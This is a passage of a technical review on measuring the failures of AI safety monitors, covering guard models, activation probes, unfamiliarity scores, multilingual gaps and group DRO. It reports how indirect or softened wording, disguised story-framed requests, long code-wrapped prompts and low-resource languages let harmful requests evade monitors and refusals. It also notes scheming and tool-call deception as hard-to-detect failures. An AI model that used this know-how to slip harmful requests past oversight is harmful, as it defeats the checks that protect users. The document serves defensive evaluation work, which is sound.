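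Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Feng and colleagues trained a model to predict safe conversations word piece by word piece, then ran it on new ones. If the model gives the N tokens of a conversation the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_N) / N).

A model that gave every token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Perplexity is good for detecting sycophancy, where unusual praise runs through the whole answer, but bad for detecting deception about tool calls, where the few surprising tokens barely affect the average.

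Mahalanobis distance uses the guard's internal activations instead. Feng and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token of each safe training conversation and calculated their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the activations vary in each direction. For a new conversation with activations x,

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

For a single activation, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. A small departure therefore gives a large value in a direction where safe training conversations vary little.

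The final score is

combined score = guard score + λ × unfamiliarity score,

where λ controls how much unfamiliarity counts. Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that didn't lower recall on familiar harm at a 1% false positive rate. They used none of the seven unfamiliar failures to choose it, since an operator wouldn't have examples of a failure that nobody had foreseen.

With both measures added, average recall rose from 38.8% to 45.7%, or from 31.3% to 39.2% excluding the familiar harm. Recall rose from 46% to 70% on jailbreaks and from 37% to 51% on scheming. But it stayed below 3% on insecure code and both kinds of tool deception, where the guard was already weakest. Distance alone did slightly better on these, reaching at most 8.5%, on hidden tool calls.

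The gain also depended on the model and the threshold. With both measures, the smallest Qwen guard had an average recall of 36.7%, slightly better than the 36.0% of a guard about 20 times larger without them. Adding both measures to the largest Gemma model raised recall by only 0.4 points. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings didn't suit a model of that size. With a stricter threshold that flagged 0.5% of familiar safe conversations, the gain for the 9-billion-parameter guard shrank to between 1 and 2.5 points.

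Feng and colleagues also combined five guards by taking the highest of their scores. Average recall fell slightly, to 37.1%, because the guards' scores were highly correlated.

### Harmless conversations that look unfamiliar

The 1% false positive rate applies only to safe conversations that resemble the training data. To test less similar ones, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them, but it flagged 10.9% with perplexity added and 98.4% with Mahalanobis distance.

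The guard's zero isn't evidence that it understands Swahili, because the test contained no harmful Swahili conversations.

The 98.4% false-alarm rate on Swahili shows the risk of treating rarity as a sign of danger. If Swahili made up 1% of a service's harmless traffic and the guard flagged 1% of the rest, the Swahili conversations would roughly double the number of false alarms. An operator that blocked every flagged conversation would in effect shut Swahili speakers out of the service. Operators could more safely treat unfamiliarity as a reason for a closer look, provided the reviewer can read Swahili.

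Feng and colleagues argue that developers can easily remove such false alarms once they have checked that the inputs are harmless. When they added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data for the distance measure, the false positive rate fell to 7.6%, while average recall on the other test sets stayed at 44.8%. This is a large improvement from little data, but the rate is still more than seven times the 1% target, and the operator has to know which group to add. The 20 conversations also came from the same translated source as the test, so more varied Swahili might require more examples.

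The distance is measured relative to the spread of the training data, which helps explain why so few examples can matter. Suppose 40,000 training conversations have a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, and Swahili conversations lie 200 units from the mean. Adding 20 of them raises the variance in that direction from 1 to about 21, and the distance of a Swahili conversation falls from 200 to about 44. The distance of a harmful Swahili conversation in the same place would fall equally. The added examples could therefore remove the extra protection along with the false alarms, though Feng and colleagues didn't test harmful conversations in Swahili.

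*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) reports a more optimistic result. Its monitor, T3, learns only from safe English prompts and flags whatever lies far from them. The better version of T3 had an AUROC of about 98% in each of 14 languages on one multilingual test, and the paper presents this as evidence that operators don't need to calibrate the monitor for each language. However, the harmful prompts came from the multilingual test, while the harmless ones came from T3's own safe corpus, so a monitor that flagged every French prompt would do well on the French part. The results therefore don't show that T3 would pass harmless French prompts, and Feng and colleagues' distance measure got harmless prompts of that kind wrong.

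Measures of unfamiliarity are also poor at detecting harm that looks ordinary. On XSTest, a set of plainly worded prompts, the two versions of T3 had AUROCs of 58% and 68%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

### The same request in softer words

Harmful requests can look ordinary because people often imply what they want instead of stating it. To test monitors on such requests, Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. Only 14 were originally worded indirectly, so testing a monitor on the originals would have shown little about how well it handles indirect wording.

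The three versions of each request differ only in how openly they state the aim. The indirect version implies it, for example through a hypothetical or a harmless-sounding pretext. The direct version states it in neutral language, and the blunt version also spells out the harmful purpose. Two people checked 100 sets of three. They judged that the versions kept the same intent in 97% and 100% of the sets, respectively, and picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%.

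The protected model, Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones at least once in eight tries. It refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in a softer form. Two automated graders compared these answers with the original requests, and for 297 of the 344, both found at least one answer that gave the harmful help originally requested.

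The table below uses thresholds that flag 1% of benign prompts. The last column shows how many of the 344 requests had a version that passed the monitor and that the model answered.

| Monitor | Blunt requests flagged | Indirect, refused by the model | Indirect, answered by the model | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 94% | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 99% | 55% | 26% | 245 |
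| WildGuard | 99% | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 76% | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 94% | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 99% | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 87% | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Recall on answered requests matters most, since a flag on the others prevents no harmful answer. If the model answers a share a of the harmful requests, then

overall recall = a × recall on answered requests + (1 − a) × recall on refused requests.

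For indirect wording, a is 53%. The attention probe's overall recall is 45%, but it would stop only 22% of the requests that get an answer. Qwen3Guard has lower overall recall (40%) but would stop more of the answered requests (26%), so an operator who compared only overall recall could choose the less useful monitor. Flags on refused requests can still have some value, for example in identifying users who may try again with different wording.

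The probes had the highest recall on refused requests but caught fewer than a quarter of the answered ones. They depend on the protected model's internal signal of harm. Soft wording weakens that signal, so the probes tend to miss the same requests that the model answers.

Answered requests might be milder than refused ones, which would make them harder for any monitor to flag. Karne checked this by splitting the indirect requests into eight categories of harm. In every category, the pooled recall of the four text monitors was 1.1 to 1.9 times as high on refused requests as on answered ones. Differences between categories are therefore unlikely to explain the gap, although severity can still vary within a category. He also repeated the test of the text monitors with a second protected model, Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the indirect requests. Llama Guard 3 again had the largest gap, while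 gpt-oss-safeguard had almost none on indirect wording.

An experiment on Qwen3Guard's activations suggests that the guard treats bluntness itself as a sign of harm. Karne calculated the average change in activations between indirect and blunt versions of requests, then added that change to the activations for other indirect requests without altering their text. The share flagged rose from 26% to 100%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. When he calculated the change from harmless requests instead, the share flagged still rose to 96%. This is one experiment on one guard, but if the guard responded only to intent, a change calculated from harmless requests should not have such a strong effect.

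### Combining several monitors

Adding a second monitor helped very little once false positives were taken into account. Karne tested all 21 pairs of the seven monitors, counting a request as flagged if either monitor flagged it. With each monitor at its usual threshold, the best pair missed 108 of the 344 requests, while gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 153. But the pair also flagged 1.8% of benign prompts, and at that false positive rate gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116.

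When a pair of monitors was limited to a total false positive rate of 1%, both needed stricter thresholds. The best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, then had 163 misses, more than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. Using all seven monitors raised this to 184. Averaging two monitors' scores beat the best single monitor for only one of the 21 pairs, which had 133 misses.

Karne's explanation is that the monitors miss the same kind of request. If two monitors missed requests independently, the share that both missed would be the product of their separate miss rates. For 15 of the 21 pairs, the share was higher. But his figures suggest that the stricter thresholds matter at least as much. Even with independent errors, the best pair would have missed 149 requests, hardly better than the 153 that gpt-oss-safeguard missed alone.

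Allowing more false alarms helps some monitors considerably. At a false positive rate of 10%, which few operators could accept, WildGuard missed only 39 of the 344 requests, but Llama Guard 3 still missed 272.

### Retraining on all three levels of wording

Karne then retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197. He reset the threshold after each round of training. The table shows recall on indirect test requests that the protected model answered, followed by two false positive rates. The last column gives the rate on harmless requests that contain a violent word, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

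| Training | Recall, answered indirect requests | Harmless indirect requests flagged | Harmless requests with a violent word flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests at all three levels | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at all three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with violent words and a limit on score changes | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

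Training the guard on harmful requests worded at all three levels nearly eliminated the misses, but the guard then flagged 16% of harmless indirect requests. All the indirect examples in its new training data were harmful, so it had learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests rewritten at the same three levels removed most of these false alarms and kept recall at 89%.

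False alarms on violent words were harder to remove. The final version of the training added harmless requests containing such words at every level and penalised changes to the guard's scores on harmless text. This roughly halved these false alarms, but their rate was still 12 times that of the original guard.

Adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, a more common remedy for false alarms, backfired. When Karne added 1,350 such prompts to the harmful requests in their original wording, recall on answered indirect requests fell to 4%. Many of the added prompts were indirect, so the guard learned to classify indirect wording as safe.

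The 89% may be somewhat too high, because the same rewriting procedure produced the training and test requests. On 24 other sets of harmful prompts, average recall rose from 44% to 55%, so at least part of the improvement carries over to wording from other sources. Retraining had similar effects on Llama Guard 3. Karne didn't retrain any of the probes, and all his tests used single English requests instead of longer conversations.

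### Activation probes on new kinds of input

Google uses activation probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the research behind these probes and test how well probes trained on one kind of prompt work on others. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and multi-turn conversations. The test prompts included long ones that surrounded a request with computer code, and disguised attacks that put a harmful request inside a story. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

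The first four columns of figures show the share of attacks missed, and the last shows false positives on long harmless prompts.

| Monitor | Short attacks | Long attacks | Multi-turn attacks | Disguised attacks | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
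| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as an LLM judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages its scores over every token. Suppose a harmful request has 500 tokens that each score 4, and the code around it has 500,000 tokens that each score −1. The whole prompt then averages about −1. The rolling attention probe calculates a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so harmless text elsewhere can't lower the score.

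Taking the highest score creates the opposite risk, since each additional token is another chance for a false alarm. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance of being flagged. One of Kramár and colleagues' designs, which used the highest-scoring single tokens, caught every long attack but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

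Training on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. The rolling design achieved a similar result on long prompts without those extra resources. Neither approach solved the other shifts. The rolling probe still missed more than two-fifths of disguised attacks and about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, even though its training data included multi-turn examples. These misses are consistent with earlier evidence, cited in *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), that probes fail under controlled changes to a text.

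Kramár and colleagues sent only the prompts on which their probe was uncertain, about 8% of the total, to an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gave a lower overall error than the probe or the judge alone, though the error bars were wide. Such a cascade avoids some of the false alarms that come from flagging a prompt whenever either monitor does. But if the probe gives a harmful request a confidently low score, the request never reaches the judge.

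A newer probe from Reflection AI also did worse outside its own test data. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained it on more than a million labelled pieces of conversations between users and AI agents. It caught 93.1% of harmful pieces in their own test set, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general language model that read the text. On isolated requests from another benchmark, with the same thresholds, the probe's recall fell to 78.7%, while Kimi K3's was 75.5%. The probe also flagged 5.7% of the harmless requests, about twice Kimi K3's 2.9%. Kimi K3's recall didn't fall, so the new requests were probably not harder in general, and much of the probe's advantage seems to have depended on familiar data.

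False alarms didn't rise everywhere. The probe flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from an outside dataset, although its threshold had been set to allow a 5% false alarm rate on harder harmless conversations. Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had succeeded against the protected model, which gives a measure similar to Karne's recall on answered requests. The probe flagged about 93% of these attacks by the end of the model's response. However, the attacks weren't designed to evade the probe, because the attacker had received no feedback from it.

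## What causes a measured gap

A gap between two groups can come from the test, the monitor or the protected model, and each has different effects. Faulty test items should lower the scores of every monitor tested on them, while a weakness in one monitor may not appear in others. A weakness in the protected model changes how many harmful answers reach users, even if the monitor works equally well for both groups.

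### Bad translations and wrong labels

If bad translation causes a gap, the misses should be concentrated among badly translated items. Suppose translation removes the harmful meaning from a share m of the harmful items, and the monitor correctly lets those through. Then

measured recall = (1 − m) × recall on the other harmful items.

Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate 945 translated prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and 40 of them, about 4%, were rated poor or unintelligible. If all 40 had lost their harmful meaning, a monitor with a true recall of 90% would appear to have a recall of 86%. Translation errors at that rate could produce a gap of a few points, but not a near-total failure. OpenAI's service failed completely on SEA-SafeguardBench's Burmese prompts. But Qwen3Guard did well across the regional languages, so most of the prompts must have kept enough of their meaning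 for a good monitor to recognise it.

*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of translation quality directly on reward models, which score a protected model's answers during training so that training can favour the better ones. Switching to a better translation system raised their accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Arabic was the only African language among the 23 tested, so the effect could be larger in languages that translation systems handle badly, such as Twi.

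Wrong labels are less likely to cause a gap when a test reuses its English labels for other languages. MultiJail, the prompt set Zhang and colleagues used, is supposed to contain only harmful requests, but one asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English prompts as fairly open to a harmless reading. A monitor that lets these prompts through is marked wrong in every language, which lowers its recall in all of them without creating much of a gap.

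Labels can create a gap if annotators apply different rules in different languages. When Gureja and colleagues asked native speakers to choose the better of two answers, the speakers agreed with the benchmark's labels 84% of the time in Hindi, 87% in Indonesian and 80% in Spanish. Most disagreements arose because an annotator preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. Agreement rose to between 94% and 98% after the researchers filtered the items and discussed the disputed ones. Spanish initially had the lowest agreement, even though it has far more digital text than Hindi or Indonesian. These disagreements therefore don't explain why monitors tend to do worse in languages with less data.

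### Unreliable judges and local meanings

If an unreliable LLM judge causes a gap, the gap should change when people or another judge grade the same answers. *TukaBench* (2026), a test of harmful requests in six African languages, compared LLM judges with the majority verdict of three native speakers. Agreement averaged 60% on answers from Grok-3 and 71% on answers from Grok-4. On Grok-4's answers, it ranged from 63% in Hausa and Amharic to 85% in Swahili, so the judge could easily cause a measured difference between Hausa and Swahili.

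Judges do better in some other tests, but not equally well in every language. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge 9,450 answers. The judges disagreed about whether an answer was safe in 16% of Javanese cases and 7% of Italian ones. For one version of GPT-4o mini, using Claude as the judge instead of GPT-5.2 raised the measured share of harmful answers from 6.6% to 9.7%. A gap of two or three percentage points is therefore weak evidence of a real difference unless people have checked the grades.

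A judge can also be biased in one direction. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports that LLM evaluators tend to give higher scores in languages with less data. This bias distorts the measurement if a researcher uses such a judge to grade a test, and it could create a real blind spot if a company uses the judge as a monitor.

Some requests also seem less harmful, or harmful in a different way, in another country. If this causes a gap, the gap should remain on well-translated items and be largest where local people dispute the label. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers about 30 perfectly translated prompts that were unusually hard for models in one language. They found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, including a request for a US senator's Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries. But the speakers didn't review a comparison set of prompts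 that caused the models no trouble, so it's unclear whether 12 out of 30 is unusually high.

### Few training examples and surface features

If a monitor does badly on a group because its training data had few examples from that group, adding examples should close the gap without changing the underlying language model. The best evidence comes from English dialects. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe et al., 2026), an ICML position paper, reports tests of 20 safety classifiers on 50 dialects. Without extra training, the classifiers scored 82.8% on standard American English and 67.1% on the average dialect. After training on dialect examples, the gap shrank from 15.7 points to at most 0.2, with an accuracy of 97.4%.

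But for six dialects, the miss rate remained 5.6 to 6.4 points higher after this training. Lucas and colleagues conclude that safety training can't fully make up for what the model failed to learn in pretraining, when it learns to predict large amounts of text. That is possible, but poor examples or labels in those six dialects could have the same effect. Lucas and colleagues also chose dialects because they share much of their pretraining text with standard English, so the experiment is better suited to detecting problems in safety training than in pretraining.

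A monitor doesn't always need safety training examples in a language to cover it. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) trained a small guard model on 13 high-resource languages and designed it to support 100. This relies on the underlying model having learned enough about the other 87 during pretraining for the safety training to carry over.

A monitor may instead have learned to rely on a surface feature that often accompanies harm, such as a slur or blunt wording. It would then miss harm that lacks the feature and flag harmless text that has it. Karne raised Qwen3Guard's flag rate by making its activations resemble those for blunt requests, which fits this prediction. Similarly, a filter that looks for the dictionary form of an abusive word can miss the word in a language where it takes many endings. More training examples may not help with these errors if they repeat the same link between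 a surface feature and the label.

### Weak representation from pretraining

A monitor built on a language model can use only what that model has learned about a language. If limited pretraining causes a gap, monitors should do worse in languages with less pretraining text, and extra safety examples should help little. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) supports the first prediction for general language tasks, where models do better in Zulu and Hausa than in Wolof, which has less data. But languages with little pretraining text usually also have few safety examples and worse translation systems, so the pattern doesn't show that pretraining is the cause.

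Lucas and colleagues go further, arguing that developers need to build in safety during pretraining. They report that reward models pick the better of two answers 63% to 66% of the time in high-resource languages but 49% to 50% of the time in low-resource ones, about the same as guessing. If a reward model can't tell good answers from bad ones, training with it can't make the protected model safer. The claim is relevant to monitors because reward models and guard models do similar jobs, and developers often build both from the same pretrained models.

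The position paper cites two studies for these figures, but the near-chance result comes from only one of them. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model in a set-up based on LLaMA-2-7B, a fairly small model from 2023. Its accuracy averaged 63.3% in five high-resource languages and 49.4% in Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu. A variant with extra training data scored 65.9% and 49.9%. The ranges in the position paper therefore come from two versions of one reward model.

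The other study, M-RewardBench, doesn't support the near-chance figure. It covers none of those five low-resource languages, and its reward models' average accuracy ranged from 62.8% in Arabic to 68.7% in Portuguese. The best one, GPT-4 Turbo, scored between 81.9% and 85.2% in every language. M-RewardBench does show that reward models tend to do better in languages with more data. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that their main figures come mostly from Shen and colleagues and need replication. They also write that reward models of any size perform at chance in low-resource languages, but results from a single small model can't establish that.

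Shen and colleagues' evidence that pretraining causes the gap is indirect. Before safety training, LLaMA-2 gave harmful answers at similar rates in high- and low-resource languages (77.4% and 80.4%). After they fine-tuned it on safe answers in all ten languages, the rates fell to 57.4% and 70.6%. Because the training data was balanced across languages, they inferred that the model had learned too little about the low-resource languages in pretraining to benefit as much. However, the examples were machine translations from English. If the Hausa and Kamba translations were poor, the data was balanced in quantity but not in quality, and that alone could explain both the smaller improvement and the reward model's failure.

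They also tested a version of LLaMA-2 with extra multilingual pretraining. After the same fine-tuning, its harmful rate in low-resource languages was 68.2% instead of 70.6%, which they took as evidence that pretraining helps. But the rate in high-resource languages fell by the same amount, from 57.4% to 55.0%, so the gap stayed at 13.2 points.

More recent work suggests that models often recognise harm in low-resource languages without acting on it. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. To see whether the models still recognised the harm, they calculated

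harmfulness score = h · v,

where h is the list of activations for a prompt and v is the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one. They worked out v from high-resource languages only. In most of the 23 languages, the score still separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 85%, including some where the model refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful prompts.

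Harmful prompts scored lower in the low-resource languages, so fewer reached the range in which the models refuse. An activation probe with one threshold for all languages would lose recall in Burmese or Yoruba for the same reason. Resetting the threshold with one or two harmful and harmless examples in the language often improved classification. Harmful and harmless prompts were less clearly separated in some combinations of model and language, so pretraining may still explain part of the gap, but the models appear to have learned something usable about harm in low-resource languages.

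### Separating the protected model's failures from the monitor's

With a monitor in place,

share of harmful requests that succeed = share the model answers × share of those that the monitor misses.

Suppose the model answers 10% of harmful requests in English and 20% in Swahili, and the monitor misses 20% of the answered requests in both languages. Harmful requests then succeed 2% of the time in English and 4% of the time in Swahili. A company that looked only at these success rates might retrain its monitor, although the whole difference comes from the model.

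Even in a test without a monitor, a measured gap combines several causes. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate them with item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions together. They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them at four randomness settings, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered 315 harmful prompts ten times in each of ten languages, producing about 1.9 million answers in total. GPT-5.2 graded each answer as safe or unsafe.

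They modelled the probability of a safe answer as

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The other symbols are:

- θ, the model's general level of safety
- δ, how much safer or less safe that model is in this language than in English
- β, how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English
- γ, how much harder the language makes prompts in general
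- τ, the leftover gap for this prompt in this language
- α, how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero. The table gives an invented example in Swahili, with α = 2, θ = 0.9 and β = −0.1, and adds one effect at a time.

| Effects included | Calculation | P(safe) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2 × (0.9 − (−0.1)) = 2.0 | 88% |
| Swahili is harder in general (γ = 0.2) | 2 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.6 | 83% |
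| This model is weaker in Swahili (δ = −0.3) | 2 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 1.0 | 73% |
| This prompt has a leftover gap (τ = 0.5) | 2 × (0.6 − 0.6) = 0 | 50% |

An ordinary test would report only the fall from 88% to 50%. The breakdown suggests how to respond to different parts of that fall. More safety training in Swahili might improve δ, while a large τ is a reason to check that prompt's translation.

The data alone can't fully separate γ, the effect of the language as a whole, from τ, the effect specific to each prompt in that language, because raising γ by 0.1 and lowering every τ by 0.1 would leave the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues picked 40 prompts that behaved similarly across languages and held their τ close to zero. This usually worked well in simulations where the true values were known. But when half of the prompts were harder outside English by the same amount, 60% of the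 chosen prompts came from that half, which is worse than choosing at random. If most prompts are harder in a language, the method may therefore count prompt-specific gaps as part of the language's overall effect.

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, based on a correlation of about −0.10 between τ and automatic translation scores. Those scores agreed only weakly with native speakers' ratings, so the true effect could be larger, but the native speakers' own ratings correlated even more weakly with τ (−0.01). The length of the translated text in tokens also made almost no difference.

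The average effect of translation can be tiny even though mistranslating a few prompts causes some of the largest gaps. For example, one English prompt asked how to hot-wire a car without setting off the alarm, but the Bengali version asked how to warm a car up. GPT-5.2 graded 57% of the models' answers to the Bengali version as unsafe. The same English prompt accounts for seven of the fifteen largest leftover gaps, each in a different language.

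English had the highest failure rate overall, above the languages with less data. It was the least safe language for 22 configurations: all 16 of Grok's, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's five. Grok's configurations without step-by-step reasoning gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of prompts in English and 18.8% in Bengali. Failure to understand the prompts doesn't explain this gap. In a check of English and three lower-resource languages, 2.2% of Grok's answers showed such a failure, and excluding those answers changed the rate of unsafe answers by less than one percentage point in each language.

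Some of the 22 configurations share a model. When Zhang and colleagues kept one configuration per model, 6 of 16 were least safe in English. DeepSeek's overall rate of unsafe answers was only about 3%, so its rates differ little between languages. On a second set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English, but this time they included eight of OpenAI's configurations and eight fewer of Grok's. Being least safe in English is evidently common, but it depends on the prompts as well as the company.

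Low-resource languages still caused their own problems. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. After allowing for each language's general difficulty, 44% of prompts were harder in Javanese than in English and 34% were harder in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages.

### Why another study found refusals largely lost

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a much bleaker conclusion for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They tested open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and looked mainly at activations rather than answers. Let r be the average activations for harmful English prompts minus the average for safe ones, and let d be the same difference in another language. They measured how much of the English signal survives:

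retained share = (r · d) / (r · r) × 100%.

The retained share was below 10%, and sometimes negative, for every combination of model and language except Swahili in a Llama model, where it was 27%. The models' calculated probability of producing one of several standard refusal phrases, in English or the language of the prompt, averaged about 1%.

That 1% doesn't mean the models complied with the other 99% of requests, because a model can also refuse in other words or produce nonsense. Native speakers who read the answers found frequent repetition, unintended changes of language and corrupted Amharic script. The two measures also give inconsistent results. Hausa had one of the weakest retained signals but the highest probability of a standard refusal, at nearly 4%, compared with about 0.2% for Swahili. Some answers were real failures, such as a fluent Swahili reply in which a Mistral model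 complied with a harmful request.

Aziz and colleagues' results help explain the contrast with Zhang and colleagues. Aziz and colleagues graded answers, as Zhang and colleagues did, but used small open models, as Oppong and colleagues did.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Aziz and colleagues | Oppong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 16 commercial models | Three open models, 7–9B | Open models, 7–8B |
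| Languages with little data | Include Swahili, Javanese and Bengali | Six, including Swahili and Amharic | Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili |
| Main evidence | Graded answers | Graded answers and activations | Activations and standard refusal phrases |
| Finding | 22 of 61 configurations least safe in English | Refusals fell from 88% to 44% | About 1% probability of a standard refusal |

Graded answers from small open models do show a large loss of refusals, so the choice of models probably explains much of the contrast. The loss also varied among these models, with Gemma still refusing 70% of harmful prompts in low-resource languages and Qwen only 29%. But 44% is far above 1%, so relying on standard phrases probably makes the loss look much more complete than it is. The languages matter too, since Swahili is the only one Zhang and colleagues share with Oppong and colleagues.

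The activation results are harder to reconcile. Harmful and harmless prompts can still be well separated when the retained share is small. For example, if they are 10 units apart in English and 1 unit apart in Hausa, the retained share is 10%, but the Hausa AUROC is still 92% if the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 0.5. This can't explain the negative values for Amharic in Llama and Qwen models, because Aziz and colleagues found separation well above chance in similar models. The two teams used different prompts and model layers, and Aziz and colleagues derived their direction from ten languages instead of English alone. Any of these differences might explain the conflicting results.

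Oppong and colleagues also had native speakers rewrite literal translations to fit local usage, but the average probability of a standard refusal hardly changed (1.05% for literal versions and 1.15% for local ones). For these models, the language of a request seems to matter far more than whether it follows local usage.

### A procedure for finding the cause

The checks below start with the cheapest. Several causes can operate at once, so it's worth recalculating the gap after each correction.

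1. **Try another monitor.** Run a monitor built on a different language model on the same items. If its AUROC is high in the weak group, the items are probably sound. If both monitors do badly, either the items are faulty or the monitors share a weakness.
2. **Check the items and labels.** Give native speakers a mixture of harmful and harmless items, including some that the monitor got right, without revealing its verdicts. Remove mistranslated items and correct wrong labels, but report items that local people dispute separately. If an LLM judge supplied the labels, measure its agreement with the speakers in each language.
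3. **Separate the monitor from the protected model.** Test the monitor on a fixed set of labelled texts, then measure how often the protected model gives harmful answers with the monitor switched off.
4. **Compare scores within the group.** High AUROC with low recall suggests that the group only needs a different threshold, while low AUROC means that the monitor itself needs improving.
5. **Change one property at a time.** Translate missed items into English without making them blunter. If the monitor now catches them, the language is the likely cause. Then vary the wording within the original language, and use a control such as matched typing errors to check whether the monitor reacts to anything unusual.
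6. **Add a few examples.** Retrain the monitor on harmful and harmless examples from the group, then test it on items from another source at the same false positive rate. A large improvement suggests that it had too few examples. If there is little improvement, repeat the training with a base model that has seen more text in the language. A much better result from that model would point to pretraining, especially if the two models are similar in size and general ability.

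## Group distributionally robust optimization

A developer who finds that training gave a group too little weight can use group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the loss on the worst-off group instead of the mean loss over all examples. It has raised worst-group accuracy by tens of percentage points on some image and text datasets. But it fails under several common conditions, and training on equal numbers of examples from each group often works nearly as well.

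### The objective

Let L_g be the monitor's mean loss on the training examples in group g, and p_g that group's share of the examples.

- Average-loss training minimizes p₁L₁ + … + p_G L_G.
- Group DRO minimizes the largest of L₁, …, L_G.

The invented figures below compare two monitors that a developer could end up with. English supplies 99% of the training examples and Hausa 1%.

| Monitor | Loss, English | Loss, Hausa | Average loss | Largest group loss |
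|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Average-loss training prefers monitor A. Group DRO prefers monitor B, although it doubles the loss for 99% of the examples.

The word "distributionally" comes from a more general idea, which is to list the kinds of data a model might face and minimize the loss on the worst of them. In group DRO, the list contains every possible mixture of the groups. If group g has weight q_g in a mixture, and the weights add up to 1, then

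loss on the mixture = q₁L₁ + … + q_G L_G.

A mixture's loss is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't be higher than the largest group loss, and it reaches that value when the worst group has all the weight. With two groups whose losses are 0.2 and 1.0, an equal mixture has a loss of 0.6, a mixture with 90% from the second group has 0.92, and the second group alone has 1.0. The worst mixture is therefore always a single group (or a tie between several), so there is no need to search the infinitely many others. If an operator's traffic shifts towards Hausa, the average loss can't rise above the worst group's loss, as long as the new Hausa messages resemble the ones the loss was measured on.

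As with worst-group accuracy, it makes sense to define a monitor's groups by both subgroup and label, so that harmful and harmless Hausa messages form separate groups.

### The algorithm

The simplest way to minimize the largest loss is to train on whichever group is currently worst, but the worst group can change from one step to the next, which makes training unstable. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, designed an algorithm that shifts the weights gradually instead. It usually starts with equal weights and repeats these steps:

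1. Draw a batch of examples and calculate the mean loss L_g for each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight q_g by exp(η × L_g), where η is the step size.
3. Divide every weight by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce q₁L₁ + … + q_G L_G.

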